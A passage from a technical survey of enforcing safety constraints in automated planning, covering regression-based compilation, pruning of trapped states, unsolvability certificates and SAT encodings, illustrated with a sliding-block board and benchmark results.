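| Fragile block out of the centre (4) | False | No new precondition |
| All others (40) | φ, unchanged | No new precondition needed |

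The other 40 slides need no check because they can't make φ true. The compiler has therefore found the same four actions a designer would remove by hand, and the planner never generates a forbidden state.

Regression can also enforce the rule "the red block is never in the cell directly above the fragile block", which a designer can't enforce by deleting slides. For example, it gives the red block's slide from (1,2) to (2,2) the precondition that the fragile block is not at (2,1).

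TCORE is a compiler that applies this idea to the five basic PDDL3 operators. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, designed it to record the necessary history in at most one extra fact per constraint. An *always* constraint needs none. The others work as follows:

- For "red leaves (1,1) only after the gate is shut", shutting the gate also makes a fact called *seen* true. Both slides that take the red block out of (1,1) require *seen*.
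- For "the fragile block may leave (2,1) but not return", *seen* is true from the start because the block begins there. The compiler then blocks any slide that would bring it back.
- For "the gate is shut at some point", shutting the gate makes a fact called *hold* true, and the goal requires *hold*.
- For "if the fragile block enters the centre, it later returns to (2,1)", *hold* starts true. Entering the centre makes it false and returning to (2,1) makes it true again. The goal requires *hold* here too.

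Bonassi and colleagues proved that the compiled problem has a solution exactly when the original does. TCORE adds no bookkeeping actions, so it leaves the cost of each plan unchanged.

The same reasoning works for numeric constraints. *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2024) gives the example of a quantity x that must always stay above 10 and an action that subtracts 2 from it. Regression gives the action the precondition x > 12. The planner ENHSP solved 351 of 512 problems without checks on actions that cannot affect a constraint, and 289 with them. OPTIC, the best of the planners with built-in support for PDDL3 constraints, solved 71.

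### Where the problem explodes

A compiled problem with a short description can become enormous inside the planner. One cause is normalisation. Many planners convert each precondition into a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of facts, and make a separate copy of the action for every alternative.

The rule about the red block being directly above the fragile one shows how this happens. In six pairs of cells, one cell is directly above the other. For each pair, ¬φ requires that the red block is not in the upper cell *or* the fragile block is not in the lower one. Multiplying out six choices between two options gives 2⁶ = 64 alternatives. If the planner does not simplify them, adding ¬φ to all 48 slides produces 3,072 actions. An axiom avoids this because each slide needs only the condition "not avoid".

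Quantifiers, such as "for every block", add to the growth because a planner usually replaces them with one copy of the condition for every object. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) puts the expansion at |C|ᵏ copies for k nested quantifiers over |C| objects, so three nested quantifiers over 100 objects give a million copies. If a planner doesn't support conditional effects, removing them requires either an exponentially larger description or plans that are longer by a constant factor.

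The other main cause is grounding, which lists every action for every combination of objects. A designer can describe all the slides on the board with one general action, slide(b, from, to), where b is a block and from and to are cells. Grounding turns it into 48 actions. With 100 blocks, an action that picks up a tower of two has 9,900 versions, one for each ordered pair of blocks. TCORE has to create all of these versions before it can regress anything, because its regression works only on actions with specific objects.

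### TCORE against automata and specialised planners

Bonassi and colleagues tested TCORE on 416 problems from five domains of the 2006 International Planning Competition. The original problems had preferences, so the team ran planners to find plans that satisfied many of them. They then took up to five plans per problem and turned the preferences each plan satisfied into hard constraints, which guaranteed that every new problem had a compliant plan.

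Each system had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. The planner LAMA solved the compiled problems, while OPTIC handled the constraints itself. Of the two automaton compilers, Baier and McIlraith's can produce output that grows exponentially. The later one, by Torres and Baier, produces output that grows only polynomially, but it needs bookkeeping actions.

| Domain (problems) | TCORE | Baier and McIlraith | Torres and Baier | OPTIC |
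|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover (94) | 92 | 35 | 0 | 33 |
| TPP (98) | 22 | 58 | 1 | 9 |
| Trucks (79) | 78 | 41 | 0 | 67 |
| Openstack (90) | 88 | 78 | 10 | 89 |
| Storage (55) | 31 | 23 | 8 | 30 |
| Total (416) | 311 | 235 | 19 | 228 |

TCORE did poorly in TPP, a domain about buying and transporting goods, because it failed to finish grounding several problems. Baier and McIlraith's compiler avoids grounding by working on the general actions. OPTIC was usually faster than TCORE on problems that both could solve, because it spent no time compiling, but it ran out of time on many others.

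In a 2022 follow-up, *Planning with PDDL3 Qualitative Constraints for Cost-Optimal Solutions Through Compilation*, Bonassi, Scala and Gerevini tested whether compilation also works when the planner must return an optimal plan. They reused the 416 problems and gave bookkeeping actions a cost of 0. With the optimal planner SYM-K, TCORE solved 277 problems, only 34 fewer than with LAMA, which could return longer plans. The constraints themselves may therefore have been the main difficulty in many problems.

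The automaton compilers did much worse. Baier and McIlraith's compiler solved 83 problems and Torres and Baier's solved 13, each with whichever of the two optimal planners suited it better. In the Trucks domain, compiled problems averaged about 8,700 effects with TCORE, 15,200 with Torres and Baier's compiler and 497,000 with Baier and McIlraith's. Torres and Baier's compiler solved fewer problems than Baier and McIlraith's despite its smaller encoding, so the number of effects alone does not predict how hard a problem will be. A* also expanded fewer states with TCORE than with Baier and McIlraith's compiler, probably because the heuristic did not fully support the axioms that this compiler introduces.

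### Compiling without grounding

Mantenoglou and colleagues developed two *lifted* compilers, which keep the general actions instead of grounding the problem first.

LiftedTCORE regresses a constraint through `slide(b, from, to)` by finding which choices of `b`, `from` and `to` would make the constraint false, without listing the action's 48 versions. For the rule about the centre, the new precondition amounts to "`b` is not the fragile block, or `to` is not the centre cell". Adding this one condition to the general action replaces the separate checks.

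The other compiler, LCC, doesn't use regression and adds the same checks and updates to every action. Like the simple precondition method, it detects a violation one step late, so it adds an action called *fin*, which checks the last state and must end every plan. This turns the four-move route round the fragile block into a plan of five actions. Since every plan contains *fin* exactly once, any fixed cost for it would raise all totals equally and not change how the plans rank.

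Mantenoglou and colleagues proved that LiftedTCORE preserves the set of valid plans exactly, and that LCC does so apart from the final *fin*. They generated 280 problems from the seven domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, half with constraints on specific objects and half with quantified constraints. Their generator chose constraints that made the optimal plan longer. In one example, robots slide until they hit a wall or another robot, and forbidding one robot from entering a single square lengthened the optimal plan from two moves to four.

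With 30 minutes and 8 GB per problem, LAMA solved 246 problems compiled by LCC, 245 by TCORE and 238 by LiftedTCORE. An older lifted compiler based on automata could not process two of the domains. On the other five, which had 200 problems, LAMA solved 158 with the older compiler and between 165 and 173 with the newer ones.

The difference in size was much greater, with the lifted compilers producing an average of seven or eight actions per problem and TCORE about 21,000. LCC took 0.003 seconds to compile a problem, LiftedTCORE less than 0.1 seconds and TCORE between 4 and 6 seconds. These savings did not lead to many more solved problems because LAMA grounds whatever it receives. They should matter more for planners that work directly with general actions, though these still have limited support for complex preconditions and conditional effects.

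Checking one step late also tended to slow planning. Planning was faster with LiftedTCORE than with LCC on 161 of the 234 problems that both solved. In one domain with quantified constraints, LAMA expanded an average of 224 states with LiftedTCORE and about 408,000 with LCC. But LiftedTCORE's conditions were longer, which helps explain why it solved fewer problems overall.

Lifted compilation works badly when there are many constraints. Each general action has to include a check for every constraint that any of its versions might affect, whereas TCORE can add checks to only the specific actions that need them. Mantenoglou and colleagues also ran the compilers on the 2021 problems, some of which have hundreds of constraints. On the 271 problems from Rover, Trucks and TPP, TCORE solved 194, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39. LAMA often ran out of memory before its search began.

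### Robots that create new objects while planning

Grounding first is impossible if the objects don't exist yet. In task and motion planning, a robot has to choose its actions and the physical details of each one, such as a grasp, a position or a path for its arm. PDDLStream, a widely used framework for such problems, generates these details during planning with procedures called streams. It finds a sequence of actions with placeholders for the details, tries to fill them in, and plans again if that fails. Extra bookkeeping actions would disrupt this cycle.

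SAM-TD is a compiler for this setting. In *When Automata Meet Streams*, Zaman and Neary (2026) combined automata with regression through general actions, so the rules also apply to objects that appear later. They added a fact, *Valid*, that is true at the start and required by the goal. An action that breaks a rule beyond repair deletes *Valid*, and no action can restore it.

On the board, sliding the fragile block into the centre would still be possible, but it would delete *Valid* and make the goal unreachable. Many planners would detect this immediately. FF's heuristic, for example, estimates the remaining cost as if actions never deleted anything. Once *Valid* is gone, the estimate is infinite because no action adds it, and the planner drops that branch before computing any grasps or paths for it.

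Zaman and Neary compared this method with a version that blocks the offending actions through their preconditions. The two versions accept the same plans, but in the blocking version, if each of m checks has d alternatives, normalisation can create up to dᵐ copies of an action. That version ran out of time with only a few constraints in two environments, a kitchen and a tabletop with blocks. In a third environment, where the robot sorts blocks into zones, the blocking version ran out of memory at 15 constraints, before the planner started. With *Valid*, the checks are in conditional effects, which do not multiply in this way.

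Compilation took about 30 to 80 milliseconds per added constraint. Grounding took most of the total time. The planner has to repeat grounding whenever it looks for a new plan, and each added constraint makes it slower.

SAM-TD also handled ordinary planning problems. Zaman and Neary took six tasks from three PDDL3 domains and tested each with five numbers of constraints, up to 128. Each of the 30 resulting problems had a limit of 180 seconds and 3 GiB of memory. SAM-TD, TCORE and Baier and McIlraith's compiler solved all 30, while LiftedTCORE and LCC solved 22 each. Both lifted compilers ran out of memory on every Storage problem with more than one constraint. On the 11 problems that every compiler could handle, the average total time was 1.15 seconds for LCC, 1.88 for SAM-TD and 2.16 for TCORE.

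SAM-TD's constraints can refer only to facts about the task, not to the geometry the streams generate. In the tabletop environment, for example, the rule meant to keep the white block out of a danger zone refers to a fact called *InDanger*. The compiler guarantees that this fact stays false throughout the plan, but whether the block stays out of the zone depends on how accurately the model links *InDanger* to the paths the arm can take.

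## Pruning unsafe states during search

Pruning enforces the safety constraint inside the planner, so the problem does not have to be rewritten as it does in compilation. When a forward search expands a state, it can test each successor against the forbidden condition φ and discard those in which φ is true. It has to test the initial state too. For a rule about sequences, the planner also stores the relevant history, such as a monitor's location, with each state.

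Suppose again that the fragile block must never be in the centre of the board. Expanding the initial state produces three successors, and the planner discards the one in which the fragile block has slid up. That removes the three-move plan, so A* returns one of the three four-move plans that obey the rule.

### Why A* still finds the cheapest compliant plan

Let d(s) be the cost of the cheapest route from state s to a goal state, and let d′(s) be the cost of the cheapest such route on which φ is never true. If no route that avoids φ exists, d′(s) is infinite.

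Discarding forbidden states removes points and arrows from the graph and adds none. The remaining paths from the initial state to a goal state are exactly the compliant plans, at their original costs. Every route that avoids φ is also a route in the full graph, so d(s) can't exceed d′(s). An admissible heuristic h never exceeds d(s), which gives

h(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ d′(s)

The heuristic is therefore also admissible for the pruned graph. By Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's theorem, A* finds a cheapest compliant plan if one exists.

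*The Generalized Label Correcting Method for Optimal Kinodynamic Motion Planning* (2017) uses the same argument for robots that discover obstacles as they move. A heuristic computed in advance for the known obstacles stays admissible when new ones shrink the free space. But a heuristic computed with the constraint in place may not stay admissible if the designer lifts the constraint. It could give the board's initial state a value of 4, which would then be an overestimate.

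The heuristic stays admissible but becomes less accurate. On the board, the rule raises the initial state's true cost to the goal from 3 to 4 while h stays at 2, so the error doubles. A* now expands four to eight states instead of three to five.

*Planning with State and Trajectory Constraints* (2018), a set of workshop slides, calls ordinary heuristics "blind to implicit preconditions" of this kind. *Extending Classical Planning with State Constraints* (Haslum, Ivankovic and colleagues, 2018) develops heuristics that take the constraints into account. Such heuristics work with simplified states, each representing a set of real states. They stay admissible if they rule out a simplified state only when every real state in its set violates the constraints.

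One application in the slides is a power network, where closing a single switch can change the flow through every line. The planner has to solve a system of equations to check whether a state overloads a line. Because this test is slow, the slides suggest that when a state fails, the planner should extract a small set of facts that is enough to violate the constraints. It can then check later states for those facts before calling the equation solver.

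### Trapped states

Slides on the board are reversible, so a planner can always undo a useless but permitted move. Suppose instead that the fragile block can't slide left and must never be in the middle row. If it slides right onto the goal cell, it can leave only by moving up into the middle row, so the red block can no longer reach the goal without breaking that rule. The board is then in a *trapped state*, one that is not forbidden but from which no compliant plan exists.

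The red block can still move around the other eight cells, so there are eight trapped states. A planner that tests only the current state discards none of them. On this board, A* expands six states before it reaches the goal by the four-move route, and two of the six are trapped.

The amount of wasted search grows with the number of objects that can still move. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) describes an airport problem in which some planes can block one another permanently while others can still move. The search can then keep moving the free planes for an arbitrarily long time without getting closer to a plan.

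Compiling the rule by regression would help on the modified board because it rules out the slides into the middle row. FF's heuristic then finds no action that could free the goal cell and returns infinity. With plain pruning, the heuristic still treats those slides as possible.

A robot can also be in a safe position but unable to avoid a collision, for example when it is moving too fast to stop before a wall. Hu, Siu and Chen (2026), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, compute these states before the robot sets off. They define a function l that is zero or negative when the robot is in collision. The value of a state is the lowest l along the robot's path, assuming the best possible control against the worst possible disturbance. If this value is zero or negative, a collision is unavoidable under that disturbance, and the graph search discards the state before expanding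 it.

This method would not detect the trapped states on the board. When the fragile block is stuck on the goal cell, the red block can keep moving forever without violating the constraint, so failure is avoidable even though the goal is unreachable.

### Traps built from small conjunctions

Steinmetz and colleagues developed *predictors*, tests that detect some trapped states without searching beyond them. A predictor may miss trapped states, but it must never reject a state from which a compliant plan exists. Pruning with it therefore removes no compliant plans, and A* remains optimal.

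One kind of predictor uses traps. Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016), in *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends*, defined a trap as a condition that stays true, whatever the planner does, once it has become true. If the condition is also incompatible with the goal, every state that satisfies it is a dead end. Steinmetz and colleagues adapted this idea to avoid conditions. A set of states T is a φ-trap if:

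- every goal state in T satisfies φ; and
- every action that leads out of T either starts in a state that satisfies φ or produces one.

No compliant plan can start in T. A plan that starts there must either leave T, which makes φ true, or end in a goal state inside T, where φ is also true.

The eight trapped states on the modified board form a φ-trap, and the single fact fragile-at(3,1) describes all of them. To find descriptions like this before the search begins, the planner lists every conjunction of k facts, adds the conjunctions that make up φ, and then eliminates candidates:

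1. It removes any conjunction that is compatible with the goal, unless the conjunction and the goal together imply φ.
2. It removes any conjunction from which some action leads to a result that no remaining conjunction covers, unless the conjunction and the action's precondition together imply φ.
3. It repeats step 2 until nothing changes.

This example uses k = 1 and assumes that the planner knows which pairs of facts can never be true together, as Lipovetzky and colleagues' algorithm does. Step 1 leaves the red block's eight positions away from the goal cell, the fact that the goal cell is empty, fragile-at(3,1) and the three forbidden positions of the fragile block. Step 2 then removes red-at(2,1) and red-at(3,2), because the red block can reach the goal in one slide from either cell. It goes on to remove the neighbouring positions, until none of the red block's positions is left. It also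 removes "the goal cell is empty", because the red block could slide in.

The fact fragile-at(3,1) survives. The red block's slides don't change it, and the fragile block's only slide leads to a forbidden position.

Larger values of k can reveal more traps, but the computation grows exponentially with k. In Lipovetzky and colleagues' tests, building traps averaged 0.1 seconds with single facts and 287 seconds with conjunctions of up to two facts. Steinmetz and colleagues often found that k = 4 required too much computation.

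Steinmetz and colleagues also had to simplify the test for a φ-trap, because the exact version is coNP-complete. Their faster test can miss traps. In one example they give, x and y are each 0 or 1, φ is true whenever x and y differ, and an action changes x from 0 to 1. If x is 0 in a permitted state, y must be 0 too, so the action always produces a forbidden state. The faster test doesn't detect this because it drops the information about y.

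### Learning traps from dead ends

Most small conjunctions are irrelevant to the traps in a given problem, and some traps need larger conjunctions. In *Search and Learn*, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2017) therefore build traps during the search from dead ends the planner has already explored.

If the planner has explored a group of states without finding a goal, and has pruned every successor outside the group, then the whole group is a dead end. To turn the group into a more general rule, the planner takes from each state one fact that conflicts with the goal. It adds more facts from the state only while some action would otherwise lead out of the trap. In the worst case it ends up with complete descriptions of the states, which cover only the group itself. If it stops earlier, the shorter descriptions also cover states that the search has not visited.

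Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested trap learning on 691 unsolvable problems without avoid conditions. A depth-first search with no other means of detecting dead ends proved 182 of them unsolvable, and learning traps raised the total to 445. The entire gain came from problems with tight limits on resources such as fuel, where the total rose from 34 to 304 out of 325. On the other problems it fell slightly, from 148 to 141. In the peg solitaire problems, the learned descriptions never covered any new states, so learning them added work with no benefit.

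Trap learning also works for avoid conditions if the planner includes the avoid condition φ in the trap from the start. Steinmetz and colleagues also tried a combined version, which builds traps from pairs of facts before the search and adds to them during the search.

### Abstraction refined by counterexamples

Another kind of predictor groups states into blocks and searches the much smaller graph of blocks. An arrow connects one block to another if an action leads from some state in the first to some state in the second, so every real plan corresponds to a path between blocks. If every path from a block to the goal passes through a block whose states are all forbidden, no state in the starting block has a compliant plan.

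In a *Cartesian* abstraction, each block has a set of allowed values for each variable and contains every combination of those values. The planner starts with one block containing every state. It looks for a path to the goal that avoids blocks in which every state is forbidden, then tries the path's actions in the original problem. If an action is inapplicable, leads to a different block from the one expected, makes φ true or ends short of the goal, the planner splits a block so that the same error can't recur, then looks for a new path.

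Steinmetz and colleagues illustrate the process with three variables, x, y and z. All three start at 0, the goal is z = 1, and φ is y = 1. There are three actions:

- a₁ requires y = 0 and sets y to 1.
- a₂ requires y = 1 and sets x to 1.
- a₃ requires x = 1 and sets z to 1.

The only way to reach the goal is a₁, a₂, a₃, and a₁ immediately makes φ true, so no compliant plan exists. Suppose the abstraction so far has four blocks, none of which distinguishes between the values of x.

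| Block | x | y | z | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | Contains the initial state |
| B | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | Goal |
| C | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | Forbidden |
| D | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | Goal, but forbidden |

Block A includes a state with x = 1, where a₃ is applicable, so the abstraction has an arrow from A directly to B. This path seems to reach the goal without making φ true, but a₃ is not applicable in the real initial state, where x = 0.

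The planner therefore splits A into one block with x = 0 and another with x = 1. Only the x = 1 block keeps the arrow to B, and the initial state is in the x = 0 block. The only action available there is a₁, which leads to C. Every path to the goal now passes through a forbidden block, so no compliant plan exists. Although the aim was to reason about φ, this split corrected an ordinary error about an action's precondition.

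Steinmetz and colleagues tested two ways of including φ in the refinement. The *integrated* version checks for φ as it tries each path. The *detached* version checks the blocks along the path for any forbidden state and splits those blocks before checking for other errors.

### Pruning, prediction and compilation compared

Steinmetz and colleagues built these methods into Fast Downward, a widely used planning system, and allowed 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. When any compliant plan would do, they used greedy best-first search, which expands the state that looks closest to the goal, with the FF heuristic. They used A* with LM-cut, an admissible heuristic, for optimal plans, and depth-first search with the hᵐᵃˣ heuristic to detect dead ends in unsolvable problems.

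The problems came from two families. The first consisted of six existing domains whose rules were implicit in the actions' preconditions and effects. Steinmetz and colleagues moved these rules into an explicit avoid condition. In some of the lift problems they added, for example, two groups of passengers must swap places but may never ride together. An extra passenger in one group makes the task impossible.

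The second family used four transport domains with road maps. To construct a problem, Steinmetz and colleagues found a compliant plan, picked two or three of its road connections at random and prohibited that combination. They repeated this until no compliant plan remained, which gave an unsolvable problem. They dropped the last prohibition to get a solvable one.

The table gives the number of problems each method solved or, in the last column, proved unsolvable. Both abstraction methods had a limit of 25,000 blocks.

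| Method | Any compliant plan (573) | Optimal compliant plan (573) | No compliant plan exists (290) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation: check in every precondition | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Compilation: monitor | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| Compilation: axiom | 152 | Not tested | 65 |
| Pruning forbidden states only | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| Traps from pairs of facts | 279 | 196 | 125 |
| Traps from triples of facts | 273 | 194 | 137 |
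| Learned traps | 269 | 194 | 107 |
| Learned traps, starting from pairs | 279 | 198 | 139 |
| Integrated abstraction | 262 | 184 | 86 |
| Detached abstraction | 162 | 88 | 100 |

Plain pruning beat all three compilations by a wide margin. Normalisation was the main difficulty for the precondition and monitor compilations, especially in the road problems, where the avoid condition is a long list of prohibited combinations. The axiom compilation mostly avoided this difficulty but still solved far fewer problems than pruning. Steinmetz and colleagues did not test TCORE or any other regression-based compiler, so the results don't show that pruning beats compilation in general.

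On solvable problems, prediction added little to plain pruning. With the best predictors, the planner solved eight more problems when any plan would do and six more when the plan had to be optimal, a gain of about 3% in each case. On unsolvable problems, the best predictor raised the number proved unsolvable from 83 to 139, a gain of two thirds. This included all 20 unsolvable problems in a domain about hiring cave divers, up from seven with plain pruning, and 21 of the 64 Rovers road problems, up from none.

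Compared with plain pruning, the combined trap method reduced the number of states visited by a geometric mean factor of 216 on unsolvable problems, but only 2.2 on solvable ones where any plan would do and 1.5 where the plan had to be optimal. The reduction is smaller on solvable problems because the planner can stop at the first compliant plan, and a good heuristic may lead it there without visiting most of the trapped states. On an unsolvable problem, every permitted state the planner can reach is trapped, because a compliant plan from any of them would also provide one from the start, so a planner that cannot predict traps has to search them all. The benchmarks favour prediction to some extent, since Steinmetz and colleagues designed the road problems and the unsolvable ones to depend heavily on φ.

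Prediction could not help in three of the rewritten domains, which dealt with repairing fridges, scheduling production and loading trucks, because the forbidden states were the only ones from which φ was unavoidable. The planner still had to spend time running the predictor. With traps from triples of facts, it solved 11 of the 24 fridge problems, compared with 21 for plain pruning. Even on unsolvable problems, the best predictor overall proved unsolvability in two fewer lift problems than plain pruning did.

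Detached abstraction did badly on solvable problems because it spent too long constructing blocks, many of them unreachable. It did better than integrated abstraction on unsolvable problems, where it more often proved immediately that the initial state had no compliant plan. Refining the abstraction without considering φ found almost no additional trapped states.

### Proving that no compliant plan exists

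If a search runs out of states without reaching a goal, and it has pruned only forbidden and trapped states, then no compliant plan exists. But a programming error that wrongly discards even one other state could produce the same result, which could lead a designer to loosen a constraint that some plan could have satisfied. A checker can easily verify a plan by carrying out its actions in the model, but it has nothing to verify when the search reports only that it failed.

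Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, have the planner produce a certificate that a separate program can verify. The certificate describes a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains the initial state.
- It contains no goal state.
- No action leads out of it.

A set like this exists exactly when the problem is unsolvable. If there is no plan, the states reachable from the start form such a set. If there is a plan, any set that meets the first and third conditions must contain the goal state that the plan reaches.

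When a problem has an avoid condition, the planner can certify a compiled version of the problem. Suppose the fragile block on the modified board starts on the goal cell, and regression has ruled out its slides into the middle row. The certificate can then consist of all states in which the fragile block is on the goal cell, the red block isn't, and that cell isn't marked empty. The checker only has to confirm that no available slide changes any of these facts. Certificates for large problems need compact descriptions too. Eriksson and colleagues identified several logical formats in which checking takes time polynomial in the size of the certificate and the problem.

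A certificate can also show that a plan is optimal. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it. No plan costs less than B if a set of these pairs includes the initial state at cost 0, is closed under the actions up to the cost limit B, and contains no goal state at a cost below B. A* can build the proof from the states it has expanded and the heuristic's lower bounds for those still open. Logging the proof slows A* by a constant factor, provided that justifying the heuristic's estimates adds similarly little work. With certificates for both the original and the compiled problem, a designer could verify exactly how much a constraint adds to the cost of the best plan.

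## Constraints in SAT encodings

The planners described so far explore states one after another. A SAT-based planner instead describes every plan up to a chosen length in a single logical formula, which it passes to a general-purpose solver. A safety constraint adds a few lines to the formula, and the solver handles them like the lines that describe the blocks.

Kautz and Selman proposed this approach in 1992. It attracted little interest at first, as Rintanen recounts in *Planning and SAT* (2021), but in 1996 they showed that better translations and solvers made it competitive with other planners.

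### Describing the board with clauses

Most SAT solvers accept only a list of clauses. A *clause* joins variables or negated variables with "or", and a solution must make every clause true. "If A, then B" becomes the clause "not A, or B". A *unit clause* contains only one variable or negated variable, so it fixes that variable's value.

For horizon T, the board's encoding has a variable for each block, cell and time from 0 to T, such as "the red block is at (1,1) at time 0", which makes 18 variables for each time. It also has a variable for each of the 48 slides in each of the T steps. Empty cells need no separate variables, because a cell is empty when neither block is in it.

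| Clauses | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The red block is at (1,1) at time 0 | 18 |
| Goal | The red block is at (3,1) at time T | 1 |
| Preconditions | If the fragile block slides from (2,1) to (2,2) in step t, it is at (2,1) at time t | 96 per step |
| Effects | If it makes that slide, it is at (2,2) at time t + 1 | 96 per step |
| Frame axioms | If the red block is at (1,1) at time t but not at t + 1, it slid up or right in step t | 36 per step |
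| At most one move | Two different slides do not both occur in step t | 1,128 per step |

At horizon 3, the formula has 216 variables and 4,087 clauses. Most of the clauses prevent two slides from happening in the same step, with one clause for each pair of slides. A more compact encoding of this constraint gives each slide a binary number and uses six helper variables and 288 clauses per step.

The frame axioms keep everything else in place. Without them, the solver could satisfy the formula at horizon 1 by putting the red block at (1,1) at time 0 and at (3,1) at time 1, with no slide in between. Kautz and Selman's 1992 version listed the facts that each action leaves unchanged. On the board this would take 1,536 clauses per step, because each of the 48 slides leaves 16 positions unchanged, and each position needs one clause to keep it true and another to keep it false. The axioms in the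 table instead state that if a fact changes, one of the slides that could have changed it took place. *Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic* (Kautz, McAllester and Selman, 1996) adopted this form from earlier work in logic. This form also allows steps with no move, so the formula for horizon T covers every plan of T moves or fewer.

The planner starts at horizon 0 and raises the horizon by one whenever the solver finds no solution. At horizon 2, the red block can't slide right in the first step because the fragile block is in the way, so the clauses make "red at (2,1)", "red at (3,2)" and "red at (3,1)" all false at time 1. The red block would have to be in one of those cells at time 1 to be on the goal cell at time 2, so the goal clause can't be true. The solver reaches this contradiction without guessing the value of any variable. At horizon 3, it finds the three-move plan.

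*Pushing the Envelope* (Kautz and Selman, 1996) suggested a faster way to find the right horizon. If the shortest plan has seven moves, the planner tries horizons 2, 4 and 8, finds a plan at 8, and then tries 6 and 7. Their solver Walksat found a shortest plan of 36 moves for a problem with 19 blocks in about 16 minutes. Walksat makes random changes to an assignment until it satisfies the formula, so it can't prove that a formula has no solution. The systematic solver Tableau can, and on a smaller problem it proved that Walksat's plan was the shortest possible, although it couldn't find the plan itself.

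### Adding the safety clauses

To forbid an action, the designer adds a unit clause for each step that sets the action's variable to false at that step. To forbid a state, the designer adds the negation of the condition φ at every time from 0 to T. The table shows how many clauses this takes on the board.

| Constraint | Clauses added at horizon T | Shortest compliant plan | Clauses added at that horizon |
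|---|---|---|---|
| Never slide the fragile block | 24T | 4 moves | 96 |
| The fragile block is never in the centre | T + 1 | 4 moves | 5 |
| The red block is never directly above the fragile block | 6(T + 1) | 3 moves | 24 |
| Column 2 is never empty | T + 1 | 3 moves | 4 |

Adding the five clauses about the centre to the 5,443 others is enough to make the solver return one of the three compliant four-move plans. Some constraints even shrink the problem. Once the unit clauses rule out all slides of the fragile block, only 24 slides remain, and the number of pairs the formula must exclude per step drops from 1,128 to 276.

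When the rule that the red block must not be directly above the fragile one was compiled, normalisation could turn 48 slides into 3,072. A SAT encoding of the same rule takes six short clauses for each time step, such as "the red block is not at (2,2), or the fragile block is not at (2,1)". The negated condition is already a list of "or" statements that must all be true, which is the form a SAT solver takes as input. If a condition has a less convenient form, helper variables can stand for its parts and keep the formula small.

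Constraints on sequences refer to several times at once. "The gate is shut at some point" is a single clause, which is true if the gate is shut at time 0, or at time 1, and so on up to T. For "red leaves (1,1) only after the gate is shut", the designer adds a clause for each time t, requiring that the red block is still at (1,1) or the gate was shut at some time before t. *Polyscene* (2026), which generates sets of varied scenarios, unrolls its trajectory constraints over the time steps in this way. Kautz and Selman had already pointed out that such constraints are easy to write in SAT but hard to express in STRIPS. Their example required every action that picks up a block to be followed immediately by one that stacks it.

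### States hidden inside a step

With one action per step, a plan of 100 actions needs a formula with 100 steps. Many planners therefore let several actions share a step. Rintanen describes *∀-step* plans, where the actions in a step must give the same result in every order, and *∃-step* plans, where they must work in at least one order. An ∃-step plan can need far fewer steps. For example, to nest four Russian dolls, a planner puts the smallest into the next, that one into the third, and the third into the largest. This takes three steps in a ∀-step plan but only one in an ∃-step plan.

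The formula records the state only at the start and end of each step, so a safety clause can't rule out a violation in between. Suppose the red block is at (2,1), the fragile block is at (1,2), and column 2 must never be empty. In one step, the red block slides to (3,1) and the fragile block slides to (2,2). Neither slide interferes with the other, so even a ∀-step encoding allows both in the same step. Column 2 contains the red block before the step and the fragile block after it, so both recorded states satisfy the constraint. But a single agent has to make the slides one at a time, and if it moves the red block first, column 2 is empty until it moves the fragile block.

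| First slide | Column 2 between the slides | Column 2 is never empty | Column 2 always holds exactly one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Empty | Violates | Violates |
| Fragile | Both blocks | Satisfies | Violates |

Under the first rule, the plan is safe only if the agent happens to pick the right order. Under the second, the formula accepts the step even though neither order is safe.

The opposite error would occur if the goal required column 2 to be empty at some point, because the formula would miss the order that achieves it. A poster by Mattmüller and Rintanen gives an abstract example with two facts, exactly one of which is true at the start, and two actions that each reverse a different fact. Whichever action comes first, both facts have the same truth value after it, but a formula that records only the state after both actions misses this.

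A similar problem arises when objects really do move at the same time. Two robots that swap places along a corridor occupy different cells before and after the step, but they collide on the way. Švancara, Barták and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problems by Integrating Connectivity and No-Collision Constraints*, exclude this with separate clauses on the movements, since clauses on positions can't rule it out.

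One way to avoid hidden states is to use a sequential encoding, which allows only one action per step. *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad* (2026) presents sequential encodings whose size grows in proportion to plan length, whereas earlier encodings of the same kind grew with its square. Two of the new encodings outperformed the previous best SAT planner of this kind at finding shortest plans.

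### Making hidden states match recorded ones

Mattmüller and Rintanen (2007), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals as Propositional Satisfiability*, allow several actions in a step while still enforcing the constraint. They start from an ∃-step encoding and call a fact relevant if the constraint mentions it. The first action in a step must bring about every relevant effect of that step. Later actions may only repeat those effects or change other facts.

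After the first action, all relevant facts therefore have the values that the formula records at the end of the step, and they keep them until then. Every hidden state matches the next recorded state on these facts, so the full sequence of states differs from the recorded one only in how often it repeats each combination of values. Two such sequences are *stuttering equivalent*, and Lamport proved in 1983 that they satisfy the same constraints as long as the constraints don't use the "next" operator.

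In the column example, the red block's slide makes "red at (2,1)" false and the fragile block's slide makes "fragile at (2,2)" true. Both facts are relevant, and neither slide has both effects, so the slides can't occur in the same step. The formula therefore represents the state between them, and the safety clause forces the fragile block to slide first.

To enforce the restriction, the planner builds a graph with an arrow from one action to another if the first must not come before the second in the same step. If the graph has no cycles, any selection of actions has an acceptable order. If actions form a cycle, the planner fixes an order for them in advance and adds clauses that exclude selections for which this order fails. The number of these clauses grows linearly with problem size. Every plan can still be found at a higher horizon, where the planner can put each action in its own step.

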